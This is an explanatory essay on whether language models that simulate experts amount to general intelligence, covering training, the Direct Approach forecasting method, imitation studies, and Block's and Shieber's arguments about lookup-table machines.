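# Simulated experts in language models: do they amount to general intelligence?

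## Simulated experts, general intelligence and the objection that links them

A simulated expert is an expert-like character whose words a language model produces when its prompt or training calls for one. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to answer as a tax lawyer or an endocrinologist would, and the answer often reads much like the professional's own. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether enough good simulated experts would amount to AGI. Some hold that a model speaking as an expert only imitates expertise, however close the likeness. Others reply that a system that simulated all experts well enough would be indistinguishable from AGI, and should therefore count as AGI. This reply is the indistinguishability objection. One can doubt that a language model could ever simulate all experts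 that well, or that a model that did so should count as AGI.

### How a language model comes to speak as an expert

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). During training, the model receives a stretch of existing text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred.

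Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Millière and Buckner list encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code among the usual sources. A model with only this training is called a base model.

The training procedure makes no reference to truth. A specialist's case report and a frightened guess on a health forum are both just text to predict. But to predict each of them well, a model has to learn how they differ, including in vocabulary and in the order in which a clinician goes through the findings. Learning which findings go with which disease also helps, because the case report usually ends by naming the right disease. A model might do this through something like medical reasoning or through a very large store of remembered patterns, and low error on the next token does not show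 which.

A base model continues the text a user supplies, which is called the prompt. Because the training text contains so many kinds of writer, the prompt largely determines which kind the continuation resembles. In *All of RogerDearnaley's Comments + Replies*, a page of collected Alignment Forum comments, RogerDearnaley describes the base model as a simulator of the many human-like writers found around the web, with the context determining which of them appears. For example, a prompt in the form of a hospital letter leads the model to write like a doctor, and a prompt full of spelling mistakes leads it to write like someone who makes them.

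The model computes only probabilities for the next token. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the process repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different diagnoses. A single impressive answer is one sample from a range of possible answers, some of which may be bad.

Companies rarely offer the public a base model without post-training, which comes in two broad kinds. In training by examples, developers collect good answers and run more next-token training on them. The model still imitates, but from a narrower and better chosen set of writers. RogerDearnaley describes the aim as narrowing the model's range of characters to helpful assistants. In training by reward, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. The ratings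 may reflect human judges' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

Reward changes what the model is fitted to. Training with an automatic check can reinforce a line of working that no human wrote down, as long as the result is correct. Current systems have usually had both kinds of post-training after the original training on prediction, so they are no longer pure imitators. The common remark that a language model "only predicts what a person would write next" is therefore only partly true of a current assistant, though it describes a base model fairly well.

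### One diagnosis, three questions

Suppose a doctor types this case into a language model. A woman of 34 has lost weight and been tired for months, her blood pressure is low, and the creases of her palms have darkened. Her blood tests show low sodium and high potassium. A base model given only this text might continue with four multiple-choice options, because many such cases in its training text come from exams. If the doctor adds "The consulting endocrinologist wrote:", a consultant's note becomes the more likely continuation. With a post-trained assistant, the doctor only has to ask it to answer as an endocrinologist would.

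Suppose the answer names Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones, and recommends testing morning cortisol and the pituitary hormone that stimulates the adrenals. An endocrinologist would very likely write the same.

Whether a simulated expert's output matches the real expert's depends on who judges and how much they see. A panel of endocrinologists with an afternoon for questions is harder to satisfy than a layman reading one note. It also depends on which expert is being simulated, because specialists disagree with each other and make mistakes. A perfect simulation of an average endocrinologist would reproduce that endocrinologist's errors, so a hospital might reasonably prefer a less faithful simulation that makes fewer of them.

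It is a separate question whether the system has the competence, meaning a stable ability to do a kind of task, including in cases unlike those already seen. Darkened creases with low sodium and high potassium are a textbook picture, which must appear many times in the training text. Millière and Buckner compare a model in this position to a student who finds a test's answer key on the internet and copies from it without any deeper understanding; the right answers would be poor evidence of the student's intelligence. Some experimental support comes from work they cite, in which deep neural networks learned the "right" answers to millions of items that had been labelled at random, so the networks could only have memorized them. Millière and Buckner think language models can both reproduce long passages of their training text and blend its patterns flexibly into new output, and that research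 has to establish which of the two explains a given success.

The obvious way to test the diagnosis is to change the case. The fault could lie in the pituitary gland, so that the skin does not darken and the potassium stays normal while the tiredness and low sodium remain. Or the patient could mention, late and in passing, that she stopped a long course of steroid tablets last month. An endocrinologist adjusts to either change, but a stored link between dark creases and Addison's disease doesn't help with them. Handling many such variations is much better evidence of a model's competence than getting the textbook case right, even if the first note is worded identically.

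If the model passes in endocrinology and every other established field, people may still disagree about whether it has general intelligence. Those who define AGI as a system that can do the work of today's professions will be inclined to say it does. Those who want a system that can learn an occupation nobody has written about yet, or start a new science, may say it doesn't, even if they think all its diagnoses are excellent. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the definition of AGI, which varies among forecasters.

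A fourth question is whether the system has any conscious experience as it produces the diagnosis. A system might be competent, or even generally intelligent, without being conscious, and the arguments about simulated experts do not depend on the answer.

### The exchange of December 2023

On 15 December 2023, Thane Ruthenis published *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. Some researchers were reassured that language models showed no sign of hidden plotting, but Ruthenis argued that this should not reassure them about AGI. By AGI he meant systems of the same class as human beings, able to model the world and search for actions that would bring about what they want. He thought language models fell outside that class. Even models a thousand times larger would remain safe, in his view, but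 for the same reason they would never invent a new field of science on their own. He put the burden of proof on anyone who held that such models could scale up to AGI.

In the comments an interlocutor approached the matter through simulation. Language models, this commenter wrote, learn to simulate the people who wrote their training text. They do not simulate anyone with an IQ above about 180, because such people lie outside that text. Once a model is large enough to have the capacity, however, there will be a great deal of money in getting it to extrapolate and to simulate, consistently, someone with an IQ of 200 or more. The result would behave steadily enough to count as something like a single agent, and would be clever enough to be dangerous. (The IQ figures are best read as shorthand. Nobody has a scale on which 200 has a clear meaning, for people or for models.)

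Ruthenis agreed that training makes the models into simulators but rejected the forecast. His objection depended on the simulators being only approximate. He did not expect training, at any scale, to find the procedures behind human general intelligence and build them into the model. So however one prompts a model to simulate a genius, "it's not going to produce genius-level human performance", or at least not in the ways that matter. He allowed that clever arrangements in which the model writes out its reasoning at length might be an exception, but he expected them to need so much computing power that some new architecture would reach AGI first. He added that he was not strongly confident of this.

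The interlocutor was also unsure. They would not have been very surprised if a large model could simulate people of IQ 100 to 120 so well that a cheap and fast supply of them transformed the economy. They also would not have been surprised if models turned out to be good mainly at quick, intuitive thinking and needed extra software around them, known as scaffolding, to sustain slow, deliberate thought. In either case, the interlocutor worried that even a base model might not be safe "if it can become an AGI by simulating a very smart human".

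A model's skill at predicting text is distinct from the intelligence of the characters it simulates. In a side discussion, one participant remarked that a model trained only on text by people of below-average intelligence could still be superhuman at predicting what they would write next. Another agreed and concluded that a vastly powerful model trained only on such text would give a superb simulation of people who are not very clever. The simulator's power limits how capable its characters can be, but they can fall short of that limit. A bigger model will therefore not automatically write the diagnosis as a better doctor would. The prompt or post-training has to elicit the better doctor, and the model has to have learned enough to simulate one.

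Neither side offered measurements on the central point. Ruthenis mentioned that the models of the day lost track of long tasks and made things up, and that giving them room for 100,000 tokens of text had not fixed this. Those were fair observations about 2023, but they don't support a claim about models of any size. His main reason was his own theory that original research draws on one particular mental procedure, which language models lack. A commenter asked which part of the theory did not apply equally to talking, which language models already do. Ruthenis replied that there are two kinds of talk. A crude statistical program can string grammatical sentences together, but the kind of talk that passes on discoveries and keeps a civilisation going requires general intelligence, and he said language models are not capable of that kind. The commenter answered that GPT-4 already does it. Before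 language models existed, nobody knew a procedure for that either, so our failure to imagine how a model could do research is weak evidence that it cannot. The commenter also wanted more rigorous arguments, with numbers. Ruthenis agreed and said he was working on it, but called the formal description of thought a major scientific challenge. What GPT-4 does seems to fall somewhere between his two kinds of talk, which leaves open how close prediction can bring a model to the second kind.

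Ruthenis described a result that would count against his view. A system would have to take on a demanding software project, derive new theory where the project needed it, build further theory on top, and finish with a program about as good as a human programmer's. It would have to do such work routinely and in most fields, with little special preparation by its users. Another participant objected that hardly anyone could do all that unaided, and compared the test to asking a machine to write a symphony. Ruthenis agreed that the bar was high and said he was unhappy that he could offer only high ones.

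His prediction was also limited to language models "as trained today, but scaled up", without clever scaffolding. He thought that more elaborate arrangements would no longer count as just language models. A current system that has been heavily trained by reward and writes out long reasoning before it answers is close to the exception he allowed. If such a system did genius-level work, that would be evidence against his guess about how much computing would be needed, but much weaker evidence about whether imitation alone could have produced the work.

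The exchange comes close to the indistinguishability objection but does not quite contain it. Ruthenis and his interlocutor disagreed over whether simulation could ever be good enough. Neither of them argued that a good enough simulation would therefore be general intelligence, and Ruthenis had no need to dispute that claim, since he expected the simulation to fall short. The claim still needs an argument, and there are four main views of it. The first is that if no judge can detect the imitation, the imitator is as competent as the expert, and calling it an imitation no longer implies a difference in ability. The second is psychologism, the philosopher Ned Block's name for the opposing view that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour. The third attributes the expertise to the simulated character and regards the model as a simulator that can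 produce a doctor's words without itself being a doctor. The fourth grants that the skill is real and belongs to the system, but holds that general intelligence lies in how readily a system becomes good at unfamiliar tasks.

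## The view that an imitation no judge can detect is as competent as the expert

The strongest case for this view has six steps.

1. People credit someone with expertise because of what that person says and does. Nobody examines an endocrinologist's neurons first.
2. It would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine than of a person.
3. If a system lacks some part of an expert's competence, there is some case in which its output will differ from the expert's.
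4. A judge who could put any case to both, and who had enough skill and time, would find such a difference.
5. So if no such judge can tell the system from the expert, the system is at least as competent as the expert.
6. A system that passed in this way for the experts of every field would match people across most cognitive tasks, which is roughly what AGI means.

Alan Turing began this line of argument in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. Because the players only type, looks and voice don't count, and the machine has to match only the person's intellectual abilities.

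Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, spelled out reasoning that Turing had left mostly implicit. If you had corresponded with a pen-pal all your life without meeting him, you would not doubt that he had a mind, and his appearance and biology would have played no part in convincing you. If a machine could keep up the same correspondence, Harnad argued, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just because it was a machine. He required the machine to be "indistinguishable to any judge, and for a lifetime", and thought a contest to fool some judges for five minutes had no scientific interest.

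Harnad drew a conclusion about minds, and he treated having a mind, thinking and having knowledge as the same thing. The indistinguishability objection needs only a conclusion about competence.

Harnad also thought that letters were too narrow a test. A machine that handled only text could not tell you the colour of a flower enclosed with a letter. He therefore preferred a Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to match everything people can do in the world as well as on paper. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later arranged such tests in a hierarchy, from fragments of human ability through the pen-pal and the robot to a machine with the same internal workings as a person. A consultant could do much of their work by letter, but could not feel a patient's thyroid that way. For a language model, the argument covers only work that people could do by correspondence.

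Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, stated the principle as "indistinguishability implies competence". They worked at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and wanted to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that could do human work.

Even if an undetectable imitation must be as competent as the expert, failing to pass as an expert is no evidence of incompetence. A strong player may immediately recognise a superb Go program by moves no professional would choose. A post-trained assistant might be recognisable by its tidy lists and still diagnose better than the consultant. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the difficulty of imitating people as an upper limit on the difficulty of matching their performance, since there may be easier ways to match it.

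### How much text a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu measure the quality of an imitation by its k-performance, the average number of samples a given judge needs to tell the model reliably from a human expert. In language, a sample is a token; in chess, it could be a single move. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognise a chess program, and nearly all games end sooner, the grandmaster will seldom recognise it from one game. Barnett and Besiroglu would expect such a program to play about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

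They connect this number to the negative-logarithm error that developers already measure in training. Averaged over many tokens, that error is called cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy + D

Entropy is the part of the error that no model can remove. Experts don't all write the same sentence about the same patient, so even a predictor with exactly the right probabilities would often fail to predict what an expert writes. D, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra error that arises because the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. It is zero only if they match the experts' exactly. Both entropy and D are measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

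Suppose endocrinologists write "cortisol" half the time at a certain point in their notes and one other word the rest of the time. The entropy there is 0.693 nats. If the model gives "cortisol" a probability of 0.4 and the other word 0.6, its average error is 0.714 nats. D is the difference, about 0.02 nats.

An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds on human and machine. At each token, the judge divides the probability that an expert would write it by the probability that the model would, takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total. "Cortisol" adds ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, which favours the human. The other word subtracts 0.18. If a human wrote the text, each happens half the time and the total rises by about 0.02 per token on average, which is D again. (If the model wrote it, the total falls at a rate that is nearly the same when the imitation is close.)

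The judge stops on becoming confident enough, say with probability g of being right. In terms of the running total, that happens at ln(g/(1−g)) for "human" or at the same distance below zero for "machine". When a human is writing, the judge ends at the upper limit with probability g and at the lower one with probability 1−g, so the total at the end averages (2g−1) × ln(g/(1−g)). A theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald allows one to divide this by the average gain per token to get the average number of tokens:

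tokens needed ≈ (2g − 1) × ln(g/(1 − g)) / D

For g = 0.9, the numerator is 0.8 × 2.197, or about 1.76. If D is 0.01 nats per token, an ideal judge needs about 176 tokens, or a fairly long paragraph.

No person knows the exact probability of each word, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor. The same arithmetic applies whether the judge reacts too weakly to every piece of evidence or notices only a fixed fraction of it. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal would need about 8,800 tokens, more than a typical scientific paper contains. Halving D doubles the ideal judge's requirement to about 350 tokens and the slower judge's to about 17,600.

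### From training error to a forecast

To predict D for future models, Barnett and Besiroglu used the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training text. As models and data grow, the error falls towards a floor. If that floor is the entropy of the text, the error above it is D. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, used the same law to derive a rule of thumb that a hundred times more computing halves D, and so doubles the length of text over which a model can pass.

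A forecast based on this requires two more numbers, the slowdown factor and the length over which a model would have to pass before it could do the work. Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of either, so they asked members of Epoch's team for estimates. The 15th and 85th percentiles of the 2023 estimates were about 10 and 289 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. The forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which is a different threshold from AGI.

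The required D depends heavily on the judge's speed and the length of the text. With the slowest judge and the shortest text, a D of about 0.16 nats per token is enough. With the fastest judge and the longest text, D has to fall to about 0.00012. Error declines so slowly with computing power that, by Liu's version of the law, the gap between these values corresponds to about 20 orders of magnitude of computing. Both extremes are unlikely combinations, and the central estimates lie much closer together. Still, Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised an earlier forecasting method for a spread of about that size.

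They proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop as soon as they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Liu instead roughly estimated a slowdown of 5 to 14 from a public game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. That is at the low end of Epoch's range. However, the players could ask questions, whereas the formula describes a judge who only reads, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

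With a slowdown of 10, Liu calculated that GPT-4 would last about 170 tokens. To last for a 4,000-word scientific paper, a model would need about two billion times GPT-4's training computation, which Liu priced at some 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT trained only to predict text. This is a reasonable way to read an upper limit. An absurdly high limit is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because developers will look for cheaper methods, and training by reward has since become one.

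Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the method, which Epoch called the Direct Approach, with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The median slowdown was 53. The required length had an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which Epoch anchored to the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. Because the method gives an upper limit, Epoch scaled the distribution of computing requirements by five sevenths to put more weight on lower values. The default settings gave a 57 percent probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. Epoch warned that these probabilities were not its authors' all-things-considered views and described the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

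Epoch revised the model several times during 2023 and switched off its interactive controls in March 2024 to suit a new website. Epoch tried to replicate the Chinchilla law and found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind presented. According to *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' May 2024 guide to the method, correcting these inconsistencies would make the forecast dates earlier.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch's later model of automation and economic growth, lets users set the requirements for full automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes GATE as getting its computing requirement from "biological anchors", the older method that starts from the computing needed to train something like a human brain. So Epoch seems to have used the Direct Approach, and later another method, to estimate a very uncertain quantity. This has little bearing on whether indistinguishability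 implies competence, because one could accept that claim and still reject every number in the forecast.

### What the average can hide

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, accepted that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote a body of code, that is enough to show that the AI can program. Most of Sempere's doubts were about the assumptions used to turn this principle into a calculation. One of these doubts concerned models whose output is almost always convincing but occasionally contains a clear giveaway, like the malformed hands in some computer-generated pictures.

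A failure can matter much more than its share of the text suggests. A model could write 500-token consultant's notes that match endocrinologists' notes exactly, except at the one token that names the disease, where endocrinologists are right 90 percent of the time and the model 50 percent. The divergence at that token is about 0.37 nats. Averaged over the whole note, it is only 0.0007 nats per token, less than a tenth of the value in the calculation above. An ideal judge would still detect the model after about five notes. A judge 50 times slower would need about 240 notes, or nearly 120,000 tokens, so the model is an excellent imitation by Epoch's measure even though it misdiagnoses half its patients.

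A real endocrinologist who knew the right diagnoses would not need 240 notes to detect the imitation, because she would look straight at the diagnosis and a few wrong ones would be enough. Expert judges are probably very slow to notice small oddities in word choice but quick to notice a mistake in the line that matters, so a single slowdown factor can't describe them well. Sempere similarly objected that people sometimes take evidence as pointing the wrong way, as well as moving too slowly in the right direction. If they were only slow, they could learn to correct for it.

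For the ideal judge, the principle is close to a theorem. The total divergence over a document is D times the number of tokens. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the chance of any outcome one could read off the document, such as a correct diagnosis, differs between model and expert by at most the square root of half that total. This guarantees a difference of at most ten percentage points over a 5,600-token paper only if D is below about 0.0000036 nats per token. But a human judge with Epoch's median slowdown would need a whole paper of that length to detect a model with a D of about 0.017, nearly 5,000 times that limit.

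The guarantee covers the worst case. In practice, much of the divergence will be harmless differences in style, so a model may well match the experts' results long before its D gets that low. But over a wide range of D, a model can pass human judges and still be a worse doctor than the experts. The slowdown factor makes the imitation easier to achieve by weakening the judge, which doesn't make the model more competent.

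Several readers of *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett's LessWrong post about the method, raised similar worries in the comments. One pointed out that the scaling law doesn't include the quality of the training text. If developers have already used nearly all the scientific papers, later models might keep reducing their average error on other kinds of text without getting better at science. Another thought that average error mixes the ability to recite or recombine what one knows with the ability to work out something new. This reader suggested testing whether a model given only the information Newton had before he found his laws of motion could arrive at something equivalent.

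Barnett agreed with much of the criticism but did not think it fatal. He had no scaling data for scientific text and wanted some. He also corrected a common misreading of the method, which compares long stretches of writing by models and people, not how well they guess the next word. Models were already better than people at guessing the next word, but the comparison of longer writing is much more favourable to people.

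### Recorded text and new situations

D compares a model with people over situations that people have already written about, in the proportions in which they wrote about them. Competence also includes handling situations that are rare or absent in that writing. For example, patients who have just stopped taking steroid tablets are rare in the records, so a model that always gets these cases wrong adds very little to its average error. In a clinic that sees many such patients, the same fault would be serious.

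Research is the hardest example. One commenter on Barnett's post objected that an important new paper is not a sample from the existing distribution of papers, because it goes beyond them. A model might then pass by coherently restating what is already known. Barnett replied that he wanted to know how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that exact copying of the training text was irrelevant. He noted that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write new poems, which suggested that they had learned some of what people do when they write. This is a fair answer to the claim that prediction can only reproduce old text, but it helps less with science, because a poem, unlike a research paper, does not have to be correct.

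Another commenter said that scientists spend heavily on equipment because they have to check their ideas against the world, which they can't do by reading. Barnett agreed with this too. He expected his method to show when models could reason as well as people over long stretches of text, but he called it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow soon after.

The length of a finished text may also be a poor guide to the thinking behind it. Another commenter said that the equations that describe reality are usually short, but whoever finds them has to keep a great many things in mind. If so, a model that can pass as a scientist for the length of a paper has done so only in the part of the work that scientists write up.

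The calculation also assumes that language is stationary, meaning that the statistics of the text do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that one sufficiently long sample represents the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu said that real languages are neither, but defended the assumption as a useful approximation. It may be a good one for ordinary prose, but medical writing changed within a few months of the arrival of COVID-19. A model trained on the text of 2018 could have had a very low D on that text and no information about the disease described in the new notes. Sempere wondered whether texts that contain new discoveries break the assumption, since no training set includes texts from the future. A commenter on LessWrong added that what people write depends on events the text does not contain, such as what the consultant saw at the bedside, and thought that ignoring this probably makes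 the forecast dates too early.

None of this refutes the claim about a judge who can pose any case. But it does mean that a low error on recorded text, which is what developers can measure, is not the same as passing such a judge.

### Judges who prefer the worse answer

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) shows how badly a weak judge can go wrong. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models to imitate ChatGPT, which was then much more capable than those models. They wanted to check reports from several groups that such imitators came close to the original at very little cost.

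They started from base models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained them on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. They hired about 70 crowd workers to judge answers to 255 prompts the models had not been trained on. For each prompt, a worker compared an answer from ChatGPT with one from an imitator, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called them equal. The workers rated about 70 percent of the imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

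The results were different on tests with known right answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT's conversations and 15 afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10. The broad imitation training also did not improve results on tests of general knowledge or programming, even when the models got more of it.

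The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained imitator also did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the untrained model and 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT. Nearly all of the imitator's answers had an authoritative tone. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, the imitator produced an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

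The way D is calculated may explain why this is easy to do. Every training example shows ChatGPT's style, but any particular fact appears in very few of them. A little training can therefore bring a model closer to ChatGPT on many tokens without making it more accurate on the few that carry the facts.

The experiment is limited evidence against the principle. The workers said which answers they preferred but were not asked to identify which came from ChatGPT, so their preferences don't show whether they could tell the two apart. They were also not experts, and Gudibande and colleagues had removed the programming prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4 showed the same trends when it acted as the judge, so replacing the crowd with a more knowledgeable machine did not expose the difference between the imitators and ChatGPT. The imitated "expert" was a chatbot, and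 the imitators were small models by the standards of the time.

One result supports the other side, since imitation passed on some real ability when the training examples covered that ability. Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, and its score rose from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31.

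### A stronger judge and a live examination

Defenders of the principle can respond by strengthening the judge. Harnad did not have in mind crowd workers who can't check an answer, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with special tools and unlimited time. A specialist with a textbook would have quickly caught the wrong answer about machine learning. Defenders can also make the test interactive, so that the judge chooses the cases, changes a detail and asks what follows. These changes address the weak raters and most of the problem with averages, because a good examiner goes straight to the cases where an imitator is likely to fail.

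The calculation also no longer applies when an examiner chooses the questions, because the formula describes a judge who reads text as it comes. The examiner looks for the largest difference that any line of questioning could reveal, so a model might have a tiny average D and still fail on the tenth well-chosen question. The scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu used tracks average error, not the worst case. A strong enough examiner makes the principle much safer, but nobody can tell from a model's training error when it will pass.

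A judge can also be too demanding. *Peeking Behind the Screen*, an article on the standard Turing test, argues that if judges administered the test rigorously, only something that had lived a human life in an essentially human body could pass. The article compares this to a strength test that requires lifting a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test can't identify strong people. A simulated endocrinologist could similarly fail because it had never been tired after a night on call, which has little to do with whether it can treat Addison's disease.

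The obvious remedy is to tell the examiners to ignore differences that don't bear on the job. To decide which differences do, they would have to judge the candidate's competence directly, much as a medical board does, instead of whether the candidate seems human. This would be a better test for a hospital to use, but it gives up the original claim of the indistinguishability objection. The claim is now that a system that passes every relevant examination is competent. Few people would deny that, but they would ask whether the examinations were thorough enough and who would set them for an occupation nobody has practised yet.

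Also, no actual test can meet Harnad's standard of "any judge, and for a lifetime". Every examination ends, and a pass is evidence about how the candidate would have done on the questions nobody asked. When the candidate is human, examiners interpret that evidence knowing roughly how people learn medicine, and that nobody memorises the answer to every possible question. They cannot assume the same of a machine, and Block's argument for psychologism relies on an imaginary machine that passes by looking up stored replies.

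## The view that intelligence depends on how the answers are produced

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation for up to an hour and reply sensibly to anything the other person typed. Its builders could make it reply exactly as a consultant endocrinologist would. Block concluded that the machine would still have no intelligence at all, because of the way it finds its replies.

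Block used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which nearly every adult has, and not what makes one person cleverer than another. Human judges can be too demanding or too easily fooled, so before arguing against Turing's test he removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has this capacity even though they are not using it.

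### A machine that looks up its replies

A typist can produce only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team, with plenty of money and time, that lists every conversation in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team works out what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

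The judge then types a first sentence, A. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. A tidier version replaces the list with a tree. Each possible opening remark has a branch with one stored reply, each possible response to that reply has another branch, and the machine follows the branches.

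Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and stored it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliant play in both games comes from the grandmasters. Two systems could therefore give equally sensible replies to everything even though only one of them was intelligent, as psychologism claims.

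Under psychologism, a machine can be intelligent even if it works differently from people. Block imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Their psychologists and ours then discover that Martian minds use very different mechanisms from human ones. Block thought it would be chauvinistic to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that at least one way of producing replies, looking them up in a stored list, rules out intelligence.

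Block's machine challenges only the last step of the indistinguishability objection, from matching people at most cognitive tasks to being an AGI. It doesn't undermine the claim about competence, because its answers are as good as the ones its builders stored. A hospital could use a machine stocked by endocrinologists for any consultation of less than an hour. But if AGI means only matching people's results, Block's machine would be an AGI with no intelligence of its own. Anyone who finds that absurd has accepted that the term refers partly to how the results are produced.

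*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's paper, disputes his verdict, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. One possible flaw in that behaviour is that the machine can't talk sensibly about this morning's news if its list of answers was completed last year. Block answered that the team could write the machine's replies as those of a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years, which would not make him less intelligent.

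The way the table is made also raises a doubt. Engineers could fill it by running a detailed computer model of a mind through every possible conversation and storing the results. Programmers routinely calculate answers in advance to speed up a program, and people who would call the model intelligent may hesitate to say that doing this removed the intelligence. Block could answer that the thinking took place while the engineers were filling the table. That seems the better description, but it relies on intuitions about a machine that nobody could build.

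### How large the table would have to be

Suppose a conversation is 1,000 tokens long (about 750 words) and ten different tokens would make sense at each point. There are then 10^1000 possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a table with one atom per entry would run out of atoms by the eightieth token. Ten is a guess, but even two choices at each token would give about 10^301 conversations. Block's tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but it would still need 10^500 branches if the judge typed half the tokens.

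In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and only five bits of information, or yes-or-no choices, per word. Even if the machine filled the universe with storage at one bit per Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any particle, it could last only 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second of talk multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. The limit falls to 26.9 seconds if signals have to cross the store and come back during the test. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would be enough for 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words, while the doctor in the Addison's disease example needs 34 words just to describe the patient.

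Block had foreseen the objection from size and made a similar estimate himself, of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation. He thought the objection was irrelevant because he was attacking a definition, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition whether or not anyone can build it. If his opponents amended theirs to require sensible replies without an explosion of stored material, they would be adding a condition on what happens inside the machine, and so would have accepted psychologism. He also found the amendment ambiguous. A variant of his machine that stored less might postpone the explosion long enough to finish the conversation. But if the amendment demands methods that never explode, humans might fail it too, since our methods may also only postpone the explosion.

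Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, granted that the machine is logically possible. He argued that a test can nevertheless reveal the inner condition that Block asks for, with a chance of error too small to matter in practice. He compared this to throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 out of 100 land in the red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Similarly, if a system can handle at most half of all possible questions, the probability that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. No table that fits in the universe covers close to half of all long conversations, so a system that keeps passing must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

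This seems right for any system someone could build, which is the only kind a hospital or a forecaster has to worry about. Medicine needs a stricter threshold than half, though. A system that gets one case in twenty wrong still has a 36 percent chance of getting twenty random cases all right. A more serious difficulty is that examiners tend to ask what people usually ask, rather than drawing questions at random from everything one could type, and a store of answers to common questions can be quite small.

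### What a compact system might still be

A system too small to store every answer has to exploit regularities in the answers. For example, there are about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and nobody could store all their products, but the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page because they use the structure of multiplication.

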